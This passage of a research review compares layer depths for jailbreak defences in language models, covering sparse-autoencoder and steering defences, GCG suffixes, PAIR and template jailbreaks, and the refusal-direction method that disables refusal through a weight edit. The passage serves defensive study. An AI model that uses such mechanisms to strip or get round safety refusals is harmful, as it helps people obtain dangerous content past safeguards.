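### The "clean performance" in the SAE study

Saiyed and colleagues write that intermediate layers balance robustness and "clean performance". Their figures for clean performance at different layers are no-suffix attack success rates (ASRs), which measure safety on plain harmful requests, not performance on exam questions, ordinary instructions or harmless requests. The paper reports no ordinary-task benchmark at any layer.

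It also gives the no-suffix ASR for only two of the insertion layers in its depth comparison. The table shows these alongside the same models' results from the main experiment, where the SAE was at layer 19.

| Model | Undefended | SAE at layer 19 | SAE in the depth comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.6% | 1.8% | 12.2% (layer 5) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 26.1% | 23.9% (layer 27) |

The undefended Gemma gave harmful answers to 29.6% of requests without a suffix, and the SAE at layer 5 reduced this rate to 12.2%. The paper cites the 12.2% as evidence that early insertion increases the no-suffix ASR and disturbs the model, but it is an increase only in comparison with an SAE deeper in the model, such as the one at layer 19. If preserving clean behaviour means behaving as the undefended model does, layer 5 preserved it better than layer 19 by this measure.

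The LLaMA figure is higher than the undefended rate, but it comes from a late layer, so it does not support the claim that defending at early layers reduces utility more. The difference is about 11 requests out of 218, which could be chance. The highest LLaMA figure in the table comes from a middle layer, but with Goodfire's SAE rather than one from the suite used in the depth comparison. The paper recommends Gemma's layer 20 and LLaMA's layers 11 to 19 and describes clean behaviour there as preserved or nearly so, but it does not report a no-suffix ASR for those layers or for Qwen.

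A fall in the no-suffix ASR is also ambiguous. In the main experiment, it fell in five of the six models when the researchers inserted an SAE, and the overall rate dropped from 30.9% to 16.0%. The models may have refused more often. They may also have written worse answers, which would lower the rate because a classifier that detects harmful content will not count a reply that is garbled, off-topic or too vague to use.

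The black-box tests are weak evidence for the second possibility. The ASR measured by the HarmBench classifier fell in those tests, though perhaps only by chance, while the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase went from about 4% without an SAE to 3% with one. If the SAEs had worked by making the models refuse, that share should have risen, unless the models refused in words that the rule does not recognise. Reading a sample of the replies would be an easy way to find out what replaced the harmful answers.

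The part of the claim about utility at early, middle and late layers has almost no data behind it, because the study measured how much protection an SAE gives at each depth but not how much it reduces utility there. Running MMLU, IFEval and XSTest with the SAE at each layer would provide that data.

### Comparing layers under a utility budget

A fair comparison of layers measures utility at each layer and at more than one defence strength. Most defences have a strength setting, such as an SAE's sparsity or a steering vector's length, and comparing every layer at one setting can give the wrong answer about which layer is best.

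A fairer method is to fix the largest acceptable loss of utility and find the safest setting at each layer that stays within it. Let S(l, s) be the model's safety with the defence at layer l and setting s, and let Dₘ(l, s) be the resulting drop in utility measure m. For a utility budget v, the best safety available at layer l is

max over s of S(l, s), subject to Dₘ(l, s) ≤ v for every measure m

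The designer calculates this for each layer and chooses the layer with the highest result. If no setting at a layer fits the budget, defending that layer is no better than leaving the model undefended.

Assogba and colleagues used this rule to compare defences, and it works equally well for comparing layers. They applied the limit to each measure separately, which is stricter than limiting the average. With three measures, a 30-point loss in instruction following lowers the average by only 10 points if the other two do not change.

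The following invented numbers describe a model with an undefended attack success rate (ASR) of 60% and a defence with two settings at each of three layers. The loss is the largest drop in any utility measure, in percentage points.

| Layer | Setting | Loss of utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Mild | 8 | 20% |
| Early | Strong | 18 | 1% |
| Middle | Mild | 4 | 25% |
| Middle | Strong | 9 | 8% |
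| Late | Mild | 2 | 45% |
| Late | Strong | 5 | 35% |

With a budget of 2 points, only the mild late defence qualifies, so the late layer is best despite its weak protection. At 5 points, the middle layer is best, with an ASR of 25%. It is still best at 10 points, where the strong setting lowers the ASR to 8%. At 20 points, the early layer is best, with an ASR of 1%.

Comparing only the mild settings would have favoured the early layer, which has the lowest ASR of the three. It would have left out the strong middle-layer defence, which lowers utility by one point more than the mild early-layer defence but lets through less than half as many attacks.

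The result depends heavily on how much a defence at the early layer reduces ordinary performance. If the reductions were half as large, at 4 and 9 points, the middle layer would not be the best choice at any budget. The SAE study did not measure this reduction.

Very small limits on lost utility are hard to enforce. IFEval has about 500 prompts, so a score near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would reduce the uncertainty, but enforcing a one-point limit would still need a larger test. Trying many layers and settings also makes it more likely that the apparent best choice scored well by chance, so the designer should test the final choice on requests not used to select it.

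### What CC-Delta costs in the middle layers

CC-Delta provides the kind of utility data that the SAE study lacks, but only for middle layers. To build the defence, Assogba and colleagues took harmful requests and placed each one inside several jailbreak templates. They then did the following:

1. They ran the SAE on the words of the request, once with the request on its own and once inside the template, and averaged each feature's activity over those words.
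2. They kept the features that the template shifted consistently in one direction, and ranked them by the size of the typical shift relative to its spread.
3. While the model runs, the defence moves the highest-ranked features back by the average shift, multiplied by a strength setting.

The defence also adds the SAE's reconstruction error back to the vector, so rebuilding it loses nothing. For a given set of features and strength, the procedure is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream. CC-Delta is therefore a form of steering, even though it uses an SAE, and it may reduce utility by a different amount than replacing the vector with the SAE's reconstruction would.

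The researchers tested the defence against thirteen attacks. Six put the request inside a template, such as a role-play or a fake "developer mode". Six rewrite the request, for example by splitting up sensitive words or appealing to an authority. The last, PAIR, uses another language model to revise the prompt for up to twenty rounds, based on the target's replies. None of the attacks uses GCG suffixes, so the results are not directly comparable with those of the SAE study.

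The table gives the results for the first twelve attacks. Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies, as scored by two automatic evaluators. "10 points" is the safest setting at which no utility measure falls by more than 10 points, and "No limit" is the safest setting overall.

| Model and layer | Budget | Safety | MMLU | IFEval | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 14 | Undefended | 53.9 | 56.8 | 65.7 | 100.0 |
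| | 10 points | 63.3 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 100.0 |
| | No limit | 99.6 | 51.8 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Undefended | 56.2 | 72.3 | 81.1 | 100.0 |
| | 10 points | 70.5 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 99.9 |
| | No limit | 98.9 | 41.5 | 24.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, layer 17 | Undefended | 67.5 | 68.2 | 84.5 | 99.8 |
| | 10 points | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.7 | 95.9 |
| | No limit | 99.3 | 64.4 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 19 | Undefended | 53.3 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 99.8 |
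| | 10 points | 70.4 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 92.0 |
| | No limit | 99.2 | 73.4 | 30.0 | 6.1 |

All four models can reach almost perfect safety, but only with replies that are largely unreadable. Within the 10-point budget, safety improves by about 7 to 17 points.

Instruction following generally falls first. At the 10-point budget, IFEval drops by 7 to 9 points in every model, and MMLU by less than 3. Qwen is a partial exception, because its fluency drops about as much as its IFEval score. The researchers found that IFEval declined roughly in a straight line as safety rose, and they suspect a close link between jailbreaking and instruction following. This is plausible, because a role-play jailbreak works only if the model follows detailed instructions. A defence that makes the model less responsive to those instructions may also make it less responsive to ordinary ones.

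As safety rose, the model's willingness to answer harmless requests, measured by OR-Bench, declined more slowly than its IFEval score or fluency. A budget based only on OR-Bench or MMLU would therefore allow a much stronger defence than one that includes IFEval. In LLaMA and Qwen, limiting only the drop in MMLU to 5 points would allow even the strongest setting.

The budget also affects how CC-Delta ranks against other defences. In LLaMA, adding a reminder to each prompt to behave responsibly raised safety to 77.3 with no measurable loss of utility, which beats CC-Delta at the 10-point budget. But the reminder has no stronger setting, so CC-Delta is the safer of the two if the designer will accept a larger loss. In Qwen, latent adversarial training, which changes the model's weights, reached a safety of 79.5, and no measure fell by more than 4 points. It used about twice as much training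 data.

Against PAIR, the same budget leaves the models much less safe. Undefended, they scored 17 to 22 out of 100, and CC-Delta with a 10-point budget raised the range to 25 to 36. Allowing a 25-point loss raised three of the models to scores of 63 to 68, but Gemma-2-9B only to 34.

#### How the researchers chose the layers

The four insertion layers are at relative depths of 0.49 to 0.70, but this gives little support for the middle, because Assogba and colleagues started there on the recommendation of earlier work on steering. They compared the middle layer of each model with the layers immediately before and after it, and kept the one with the best tradeoff on validation data. The exception was Qwen, for which they had an SAE only at layer 19. The public suite that Saiyed and colleagues used for Qwen has SAEs at six other layers, but none directly next to layer 19.

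This search compared only three neighbouring layers, so it could not show that the middle is better than a layer a quarter of the way through the model. CC-Delta is good evidence that a middle-layer defence can give some protection with a moderate loss of ordinary performance, and it shows which abilities suffer, but it is not independent evidence about which depth works best.

The researchers also compared 13 Gemma SAEs of different sparsity at one layer and found that neither sparsity nor reconstruction quality reliably predicted the tradeoff between safety and utility. This is a reason to measure utility directly instead of inferring it from reconstruction error. CC-Delta adds that error back, so it does not affect the later layers, and the finding may not hold when the SAE's output replaces the vector.

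### Earlier losses from refusal steering

Earlier work on steering with SAEs found much larger losses in benchmark scores. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues looked for features that were active when Phi-3 Mini refused a request for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail. They chose the feature that most reliably increased refusals and held it at a fixed high value. Like CC-Delta, their method kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the stream. The table shows results without steering and at two steering strengths.

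| Measure | No steering | Strength 10 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard test set) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard test set) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model scored lower on the benchmarks because it got more questions wrong, not because it refused to answer them. The researchers found no refusals among its benchmark answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Strengthening a feature related to philosophy also lowered the scores, in some cases by more, which suggests that the damage came from the method and was not specific to refusal. In a first test on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the MMLU score also fell, from 68.0% to 59.1%.

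Assogba and colleagues think their results differ from those of O'Brien and colleagues mainly because of the choice of features. O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a single feature, while CC-Delta often needs tens or hundreds, selected by how jailbreaks change them. A test that Assogba and colleagues ran on LLaMA supports this explanation. When they dropped both word matching and statistical selection, MMLU scores and fluency collapsed, although the model and layer were the same.

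Depth might also explain the larger loss of utility in Phi-3 Mini. O'Brien and colleagues steered early in the model, after the sixth of its 32 layers, because their SAE reached a much lower training loss there than at other layers. CC-Delta acts near the middle. But the two studies also used different models, features and steering strengths, so comparing them doesn't show that steering at early layers reduces utility more.

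## Why late interventions may fail

Saiyed and colleagues compared SAEs at different depths and found that the SAEs protected less in the late layers of all three models, although LLaMA's late SAEs still stopped most transferred attacks. They explain this by assuming that the attack has already changed the model's processing by the late layers, so altering the vector there removes little of the attack's effect.

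"Changed the model's course" could mean either of two things:

- The decision is settled. The vectors already encode that the model will comply, and the remaining layers mostly turn that decision into words.
- The effect has spread. The attack first changed a few directions at a few token positions, but by now it has changed many, so correcting any one of them leaves the rest.

A decision the model has already made might be encoded in a single direction of a single vector, and a defender who knew that direction could still reverse the decision in a late layer. If the effect has spread, a late defence would have to change many vectors in many ways at once.

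A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites every direction of the vectors it replaces. The spread of an attack's effect across many directions can therefore explain the SAE's failures in late layers only if the effect is redundant enough to survive in a partial copy. A simpler explanation is that the model has already decided to comply by those layers, and a good copy of the vector preserves that decision. If that is right, late layers are a bad place for an SAE but not necessarily for an intervention that targets the decision itself.

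Probes and interventions both provide evidence about the premise. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as whether a request is harmful, from the vectors at one layer. If it succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. An intervention changes the vectors and shows whether the output changes as a result. Most of the evidence comparing layers comes from probes and similar measurements.

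### The refusal direction

The best-known intervention comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = (mean over harmful instructions) − (mean over harmless instructions)

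They took these averages at the few formatting tokens between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply, by which point the model has read the whole request. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position. They tested the candidates on other instructions and kept the best one for each model.

To erase the direction, they removed each vector's component along it:

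h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. Doing this at every layer and every token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. With an equivalent edit to the weights, the attack success rate (ASR) for Qwen 7B rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. For LLaMA-2 7B, it rose from 0% to 22.6% with the model's standard safety instructions in place, and reached 79.9% without them. The edit did little other damage, changing the MMLU score by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each of the five families.

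Adding r only at the layer it came from had the opposite effect, making the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

These results show that changing the direction changes the output, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of layer depth. The erasure covered all layers at once, so it can't show which layers mattered. The addition used one layer per model, and the selection rule allowed only directions from the first 80% of layers.

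Arditi and colleagues left out directions from late layers because such directions might work in an uninteresting way, not because they had failed, and this counts against a general claim that late interventions fail. Close to the output, a direction may simply stand for the words that open a refusal, such as "I cannot". Erasing it would stop the model from writing those words, but Arditi and colleagues wanted a more general feature.

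#### What a suffix does to it

Arditi and colleagues also tested one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix and with a random suffix of the same length. With no suffix or the random one, the residual stream at the last token before the reply pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, it looked much like the stream for a harmless request.

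The researchers traced part of this change to attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention part. They picked out the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw on the tokens of the harmful instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they drew mostly on that instead.

The instruction's vectors may therefore still represent something harmful, while the last token, from which the model begins its reply, never receives that information. A defence that acts after these heads could not recover that information by cleaning up the last token's vector, but it could still add the refusal direction. This part of the study was observational and did not test whether redirecting the heads would restore refusal.

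#### Harmfulness and refusal

Other work supports the idea that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction's tokens and another for refusal at the tokens that follow. Their interventions showed that the two directions are separable and that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

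On a more precise version of the settled-decision reading, a jailbreak may settle whether the model refuses without erasing the information the model has encoded about the request. A defence could then try to make refusal depend on that information again, and these results don't show that it must do so before the late layers.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Erasing directions left several refusal components in place, but steering along any of them produced much the same tradeoff between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* also cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal.

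Having many refusal directions is mainly a problem for someone trying to remove refusal, who must find them all, whereas a defender trying to cause a refusal may need only one. The directions also differ by kind of refusal, not by depth. To support the idea that an attack's effect spreads out in later layers, researchers would need to show that it occupies more directions there than in early layers.

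### Probing for harmfulness at each layer

Probe results suggest that models register harm well before the middle layers, which weakens one possible reason for placing a defence there. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each layer of seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes used the vector of the prompt's last token, taken before the model had generated any output, and their accuracy reached 99%.

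In Qwen3-4B, the main example, the probe did poorly on the original token vectors but well on the output of the first layer. Its performance became steadier with depth and was nearly perfect in the deep layers. The poor start is unsurprising because, before any attention has taken place, the last token's vector holds no information about the rest of the prompt. The sharp rise at layer 1 may come from the probe detecting individual words, since one round of attention can hardly be enough to identify the purpose of a complicated request.

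The training data make this more likely. The harmful examples were 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images on the web, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of domestic scenes written by a language model. Liu and colleagues matched the two sets in structure to make them harder to tell apart by wording, but a probe that separates sexual descriptions from domestic ones may still have learned something much narrower than harmfulness. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the model uses the features their probes find.

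Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, compared ordinary requests, plain harmful requests and nine kinds of jailbreak in LLaMA-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They plotted the last token's vector in two dimensions for early, middle and late layers and could tell the kinds of prompt apart at all three depths. They also note that earlier studies disagree about which layers matter for safety, with some favouring the lower layers, some the lower and middle layers, and some the deeper layers.

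The jailbreaks stood out from ordinary requests more clearly than the plain harmful requests did. This suggests that the separation partly reflects the odd form of jailbreaks rather than their harmful content. GCG succeeded on at most 0.2% of requests in these three models, so almost all of its prompts in the plots are failed attacks, which provide little evidence about what a successful suffix does inside a model.

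Both studies find the information in almost every layer, so readability is a poor guide to where a defence should act. If a probe works at layer 1 and at the last layer, its success in the middle layers is not a reason to place the defence there.

### Signals that weaken near the output

Liu and colleagues ran the same probes on harmful requests reworded in about 15 ways, for example by adding a fictional framing before or after the request. In LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, text added before the request left detection high in the early layers but reduced it sharply in the deeper ones. Text added after the request mainly disrupted the intermediate layers. These additions were ordinary phrases, not GCG suffixes, but the results show that the layers where harm is hardest to detect depend on the attack.

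Liu and colleagues also measured where the model's processing of a reworded request diverges from its processing of the original, which it had refused. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For requests reworded in meaning, such as role-plays, the similarity in Qwen2.5-7B was about 0.7 to 0.8 from the earliest layers, stayed roughly level through the middle layers, and fell below 0.6 in the last three of the 28 layers. They conclude that the decisive override of refusal happens late.

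That conclusion fits badly with the premise that defences in the late layers act too late. If the override happens in the last three layers, a defence at layer 23, counting from 0, still comes before it. Yet an SAE at layer 23 of the same model stopped none of the transferred GCG attacks. The two kinds of attack may work differently, or the late fall in similarity may be only a symptom of an earlier change. The last layers prepare the next word, and a refusal and a compliant answer begin with different words, so the vectors have to separate there however early that change happened.

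Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, reported a similar pattern in *Jailbreaks Peak Early, Then Drop*. He wrote 300 sets of prompts for LLaMA-3.1-70B, each with a base request, a variant and a paraphrase of the base. At each of the 80 layers, he measured the distance between the vectors for the base and the variant, then subtracted the distance between the base and its paraphrase. For plain harmful variants, this difference grew until around layers 75 to 77, then fell by 6% to 13%. For the 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66, then fell by 51%.

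The jailbreak sets do not measure the same thing as most of the other sets, in which the base prompt is harmless and the variant is harmful. In Hoffend's published example of a jailbreak, both prompts ask how to break into a car, and the variant differs only in adding a fake system message before the question. If the other jailbreak sets have the same form, the late fall means that the model ends up treating the request much the same with the message as without it. The fall need not mean that something in the late layers overrides the model's recognition of the jailbreak.

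Hoffend lists formatting as a possible cause and says the study lacks the obvious control, a harmless request with the same formatting. The result is only a correlation in one model. It is a reason to run an experiment on late layers, but it can't show that jailbreaks work by overriding anything there.

Even if the override is real, it is unclear where to place a defence. A designer might intervene in the middle layers, while the harm is still easy to detect, but the late layers could then override the defence. Intervening after the override would avoid this problem, provided the defence did not need the information that the override had removed.

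### Two results from image classifiers

Image classifiers offer a cleaner test because the correct answer is known. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained probes at the layers of a classifier called ResNet152 to identify the object in a picture, then attacked the classifier's final output. The intermediate probes lost little accuracy except in the last few layers, and the attacker's chosen label became likely only there. However, the attack's whole effect had to pass through the middle layers to reach the output, so those layers must have carried it in a form that the probes could not read. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) tested an intervention. They looked for neurons (single entries in a layer's internal vectors) that mattered for attacked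 images but not for clean ones, and turned them down. In a 12-layer vision transformer, doing this only in the late layers left accuracy near zero, whereas doing it in the first layer alone restored most of it, and treating more layers added little.

The second result supports the premise most directly, specifically the spreading reading. Under attack, these neurons made up a small part of the most important neurons in the first three layers, 30% to 40% in the middle, and as much as 60% to 70% in the late layers, so late repair would have had to correct far more of them. But the experiment supports defending the first layer rather than the middle, and it did not show the large loss of ordinary performance that the case for the middle depends on. With the defence, accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 0% to 71.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 88.0% to 85.7%.

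There is good reason to doubt that this carries over to jailbreaks. A pixel attack appears at the first layer as a small deviation from a normal image, so a defence can remove it there. A jailbreak consists of ordinary tokens, and its effect depends on how later layers combine them, so the first layer may have nothing to repair. The weak protection from the SAE at Qwen's layer 3 is consistent with this. The method also needs examples of attacked images to find the neurons, which Islam and colleagues say may limit it against new kinds of attack.

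### What a late intervention could still do

After the last layer, only the final conversion into word scores remains, so a vector added there can raise the score of any word the defender chooses. A large enough push can therefore change the next word however far the model has gone towards compliance. This makes the premise that the model may already be too committed for a late intervention to change its next word too strong as a general statement.

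Changing the next word may be enough to change the answer. Arditi and colleagues found that each model family opens its refusals with a small set of phrases. In Gemma 2B, the probability of the opening token "I" separated harmful from harmless instructions well enough for them to use it as a quick measure of refusal. A late intervention that pushed the model towards such an opening would also affect the early layers on the next step, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. The attack might still succeed if the model continued "I" with "can help with that", so the intervention might have to last for several tokens.

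Deciding when to apply a steering vector is the harder problem. A vector that makes every answer begin with "I cannot" would also block harmless requests, so the defence must detect which requests are harmful. During some attacks, the information needed to do this is weaker in the late layers than in the earlier ones.

A defence can read one layer and act at another. The detector that Liu and colleagues built for Qwen2.5-7B combines vectors from six of the model's 28 layers, ranging from the first to the twentieth. It classified an average of 90.5% of prompts correctly on four test sets, against 64.7% when the model itself judged them. Mia and colleagues read one layer and, if their classifier flags the prompt, return a refusal without letting the model generate anything. That design has no insertion layer, because it doesn't change any vectors. A designer could also read the middle layers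 and add a refusal vector in a late one. The probing results support reading the middle layers, but they don't show whether the vector would work better in a different layer.

An experiment that varies only the layer of the intervention could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would take a request that the model refuses, add a suffix that makes it comply, and then restore the refusal direction at the last token to its strength without the suffix, one layer at a time. If this brought refusal back even in late layers, the decision would be settled but reversible. If refusal returned only when they restored many directions at many tokens, and they needed to restore more in later layers, the effect would have spread. Hoffend proposes a similar test, which would insert the signal from plain harmful prompts into the late layers during a jailbreak.

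Until someone runs such a test, the late failures in the SAE study are best understood as failures of one kind of intervention. A steering vector can push directly towards refusal, so experiments that steer at different depths are a fairer test of whether late layers are too late to intervene.

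## Why early interventions may cost more

An intervention in an early layer can affect nearly everything the model computes afterwards. A small error can grow through many later layers, which is presumably why Saiyed and colleagues warn that an early sparse autoencoder (SAE) may disturb the model. The case for intervening in middle layers also assumes that they tolerate changes that early layers do not. The researchers tested neither assumption, and for LLaMA they describe the opposite pattern, in which intervening in deeper layers harms both robustness and clean performance.

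### How a change reaches the output

Suppose a defender adds a small vector d to the residual stream just after layer l. The next layer passes d on and also changes its own output in response. For a small d, this extra change is close to J d, where J is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input entry on each output entry. The change that leaves the layer is therefore

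d + J d = (I + J) d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Every later layer multiplies the change again. In a model with N layers, the change in the final vector is approximately

(I + J(N−1)) … (I + J(l+2)) (I + J(l+1)) d

Attention carries a change at one token to later tokens, so h and d here stand for the vectors of all the tokens stacked together.

The earlier the insertion layer, the more factors this product has. The table shows its value for a 42-layer model, such as Gemma-2-9B, at two invented rates, with every layer making the change either 5% longer or 5% shorter.

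| Change inserted after | Layers still to come | Final size, 5% growth | Final size, 5% shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 36 | 5.8 times | 0.16 times |
| Layer 20 | 21 | 2.8 times | 0.34 times |
| Layer 35 | 6 | 1.3 times | 0.74 times |

If later layers amplify a change, one made at layer 5 can end up twice as large as the same change made at layer 20 and over four times as large as one made at layer 35. If later layers shrink it, the earliest change ends up smallest. Both are mathematically possible, so whether early changes do more damage depends on how real layers behave. Layers also respond more strongly to some directions than to others, so one vector can grow while another of the same length shrinks.

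Growth in the length of a change also matters less if the stream itself is getting longer. Models normalise the stream before converting it into word scores, so a change matters in proportion to the stream's length. If both lengthen by 5% a layer, the change stays the same share of the stream, and early insertion has no disadvantage. The stream probably does lengthen, since *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the output of the feed-forward parts grew with depth in all 11 models and peaked in the last layers.

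The size of the original change also matters. If changes grow by 5% per layer, an SAE at layer 5 would do no more damage than one at layer 20 if its reconstruction error were less than half as large. The calculation holds only for small changes. An SAE that misses 5% of the variance in the vectors makes an error about 22% (the square root of 0.05) as long as a vector's typical distance from the average, which may be too large for the Jacobians to predict its effect well.

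### What an SAE costs at each depth

Researchers who release SAEs usually report how much each one harms the model's predictions on ordinary text. They measure this by the rise in the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the actual next token. A rise of 0.1 means that this probability is typically about 10% lower.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released the SAEs that Saiyed and colleagues later used for Gemma. They trained some SAEs on the residual stream and others on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Both kinds failed to explain about the same share of variance, but replacing the stream with its SAE reconstruction raised the loss more. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because one part's output is a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in that output changes the stream only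 slightly, whereas an error in the stream affects everything the earlier layers have added. Replacing the stream is therefore disruptive at any depth.

*Gemma Scope: Open Sparse Autoencoders Everywhere All At Once on Gemma 2* describes the tradeoff between sparsity and loss as consistent across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with only smooth variation. This does not suggest that inserting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at an early layer raises the loss much more than inserting one later. For one SAE near the middle of the 2B model, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a loss of 3.05 with the SAE and 2.94 without it, which means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average.

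*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives losses for every layer, though for a small, old model with 12 layers. The model's normal loss is about 3.3.

| Layer | Active features per token | Variance missed | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.9% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 26 | 3.0% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33 | 4.2% | 3.44 |
| 6 | 50 | 6.1% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71 | 8.0% | 3.45 |
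| 10 | 54 | 8.9% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59 | 6.7% | 3.57 |

In GPT-2 small, the earliest SAE barely reduces ordinary performance and the latest reduces it the most. This counts against the case for intervening in the middle layers, which depends on earlier interventions doing more damage. The early vectors seem easier to reconstruct. Near the input, a token's vector probably holds little beyond the token and its position, so a dozen features can rebuild it almost perfectly. The later SAEs do worse even with several times as many active features. The gap would probably be wider if sparsity were held fixed, as in the depth comparison by Saiyed and colleagues.

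The same figures show some sign that errors grow as they pass through later layers. Between layers 4 and 9, the missed variance nearly doubles while the loss hardly changes, so an error at layer 4 did as much harm as a much larger one at layer 9. Layer 11 doesn't fit this pattern. Its SAE misses less variance than the one at layer 10 but raises the loss more, perhaps because almost nothing comes after it to correct the error.

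GPT-2 small also has only 12 layers over which an error can grow. At 5% a layer, an error could grow by at most 80% between the input and the output, which is too little to make up for the early SAEs' errors being much smaller to begin with. Early SAEs could still reduce ordinary performance more than later ones in a model with 42 layers, but the GPT-2 small results are a reason not to assume it.

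An SAE near the middle may also do less harm because it starts with a smaller error. *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, one developer's release for a very small model, uses identical settings at all 30 layers. Its SAEs copy the stream best at layer 11, where they miss 1.1% of the variance, and worst at the last layer, where they miss 12.7%. If larger models behave the same way, an SAE a little before the middle could reduce ordinary performance less than an early one, even if errors did not grow at all. The release doesn't report the loss for each layer, so this is a guess.

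#### When a lower loss is not an improvement

Loss on ordinary text is only a rough guide to utility. The Gemma SAEs in the depth comparison were trained on the base model, but a defender would use them in the chat model. Lieberum and colleagues found that these SAEs raised the loss on the chat model's own replies by almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model did. But on users' prompts, inserting a base SAE sometimes lowered the loss. They attribute this to chat training, which doesn't reward a model for predicting what users will type. If they are right, an SAE that pulls the model back towards its base version could lower the loss while weakening what chat training added, including refusals.

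*ScopeSAE* (2026) also reports a lower loss, using a new kind of SAE with a rule for selecting the layer. Replacing the model's vectors with the SAE's copies improved next-token prediction once the SAE used 56 or more features. The rule uses the next token as its target, so the result could have come from giving the SAE the answer, but the loss still fell when the researchers used the model's own top prediction instead. By the paper's account, this is the first result of its kind, and it is evidence that replacing a vector doesn't have to make predictions worse. But a defender wants to preserve the model's behaviour, which could change whether the loss rises or falls.

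An average can also hide which users lose the most performance. In the Gemma Scope tests, the SAEs did the least harm on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a multilingual collection, perhaps because they were trained mainly on English text. An intervention at a layer that barely affects English benchmarks could therefore substantially reduce performance for people who use the model in another language.

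Newer SAEs would allow a better test. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a few of these with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, added to the usual penalty for poor reconstruction. Measuring how much ordinary performance drops when the standard and fine-tuned SAEs are inserted at early layers would help show how much of the drop comes from the depth and how much from SAEs that preserve the wrong information.

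### SAE errors compared with random errors

Two errors of the same length can affect a model's predictions by very different amounts. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) summarises a finding by Gurnee (2024) that sparse autoencoder (SAE) errors raise the loss more than random errors do. Gurnee replaced each vector in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's copy or a random point at the same distance from the original. The copies changed the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. The gap appeared at every layer and remained when he altered only one token, so it did not come simply from errors adding up over a long text.

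The errors of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fall disproportionately in directions that later layers use. Engels and colleagues could also predict about half of the error vector from the original vector with a linear formula, and they found that larger SAEs mostly do badly on the same passages as smaller ones. A defender who switches to a larger SAE should therefore expect a smaller loss of utility, but probably on much the same kinds of text.

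These results make it harder to test the bottleneck hypothesis by replacing the SAE's error with random error of the same size. Random error would probably block fewer attacks just because it disturbs the model less. A fairer control would increase the random error until it raised the loss on ordinary text as much as the SAE does, then compare the attack success rates.

Gurnee's finding also makes it harder to use the size of an SAE's error to estimate how much that error grows through later layers. Two SAEs at different layers may miss the same share of variance while one of them misses far more of the information the model uses. The higher loss from that SAE would then look like an effect of depth.

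### Deleting and rearranging layers

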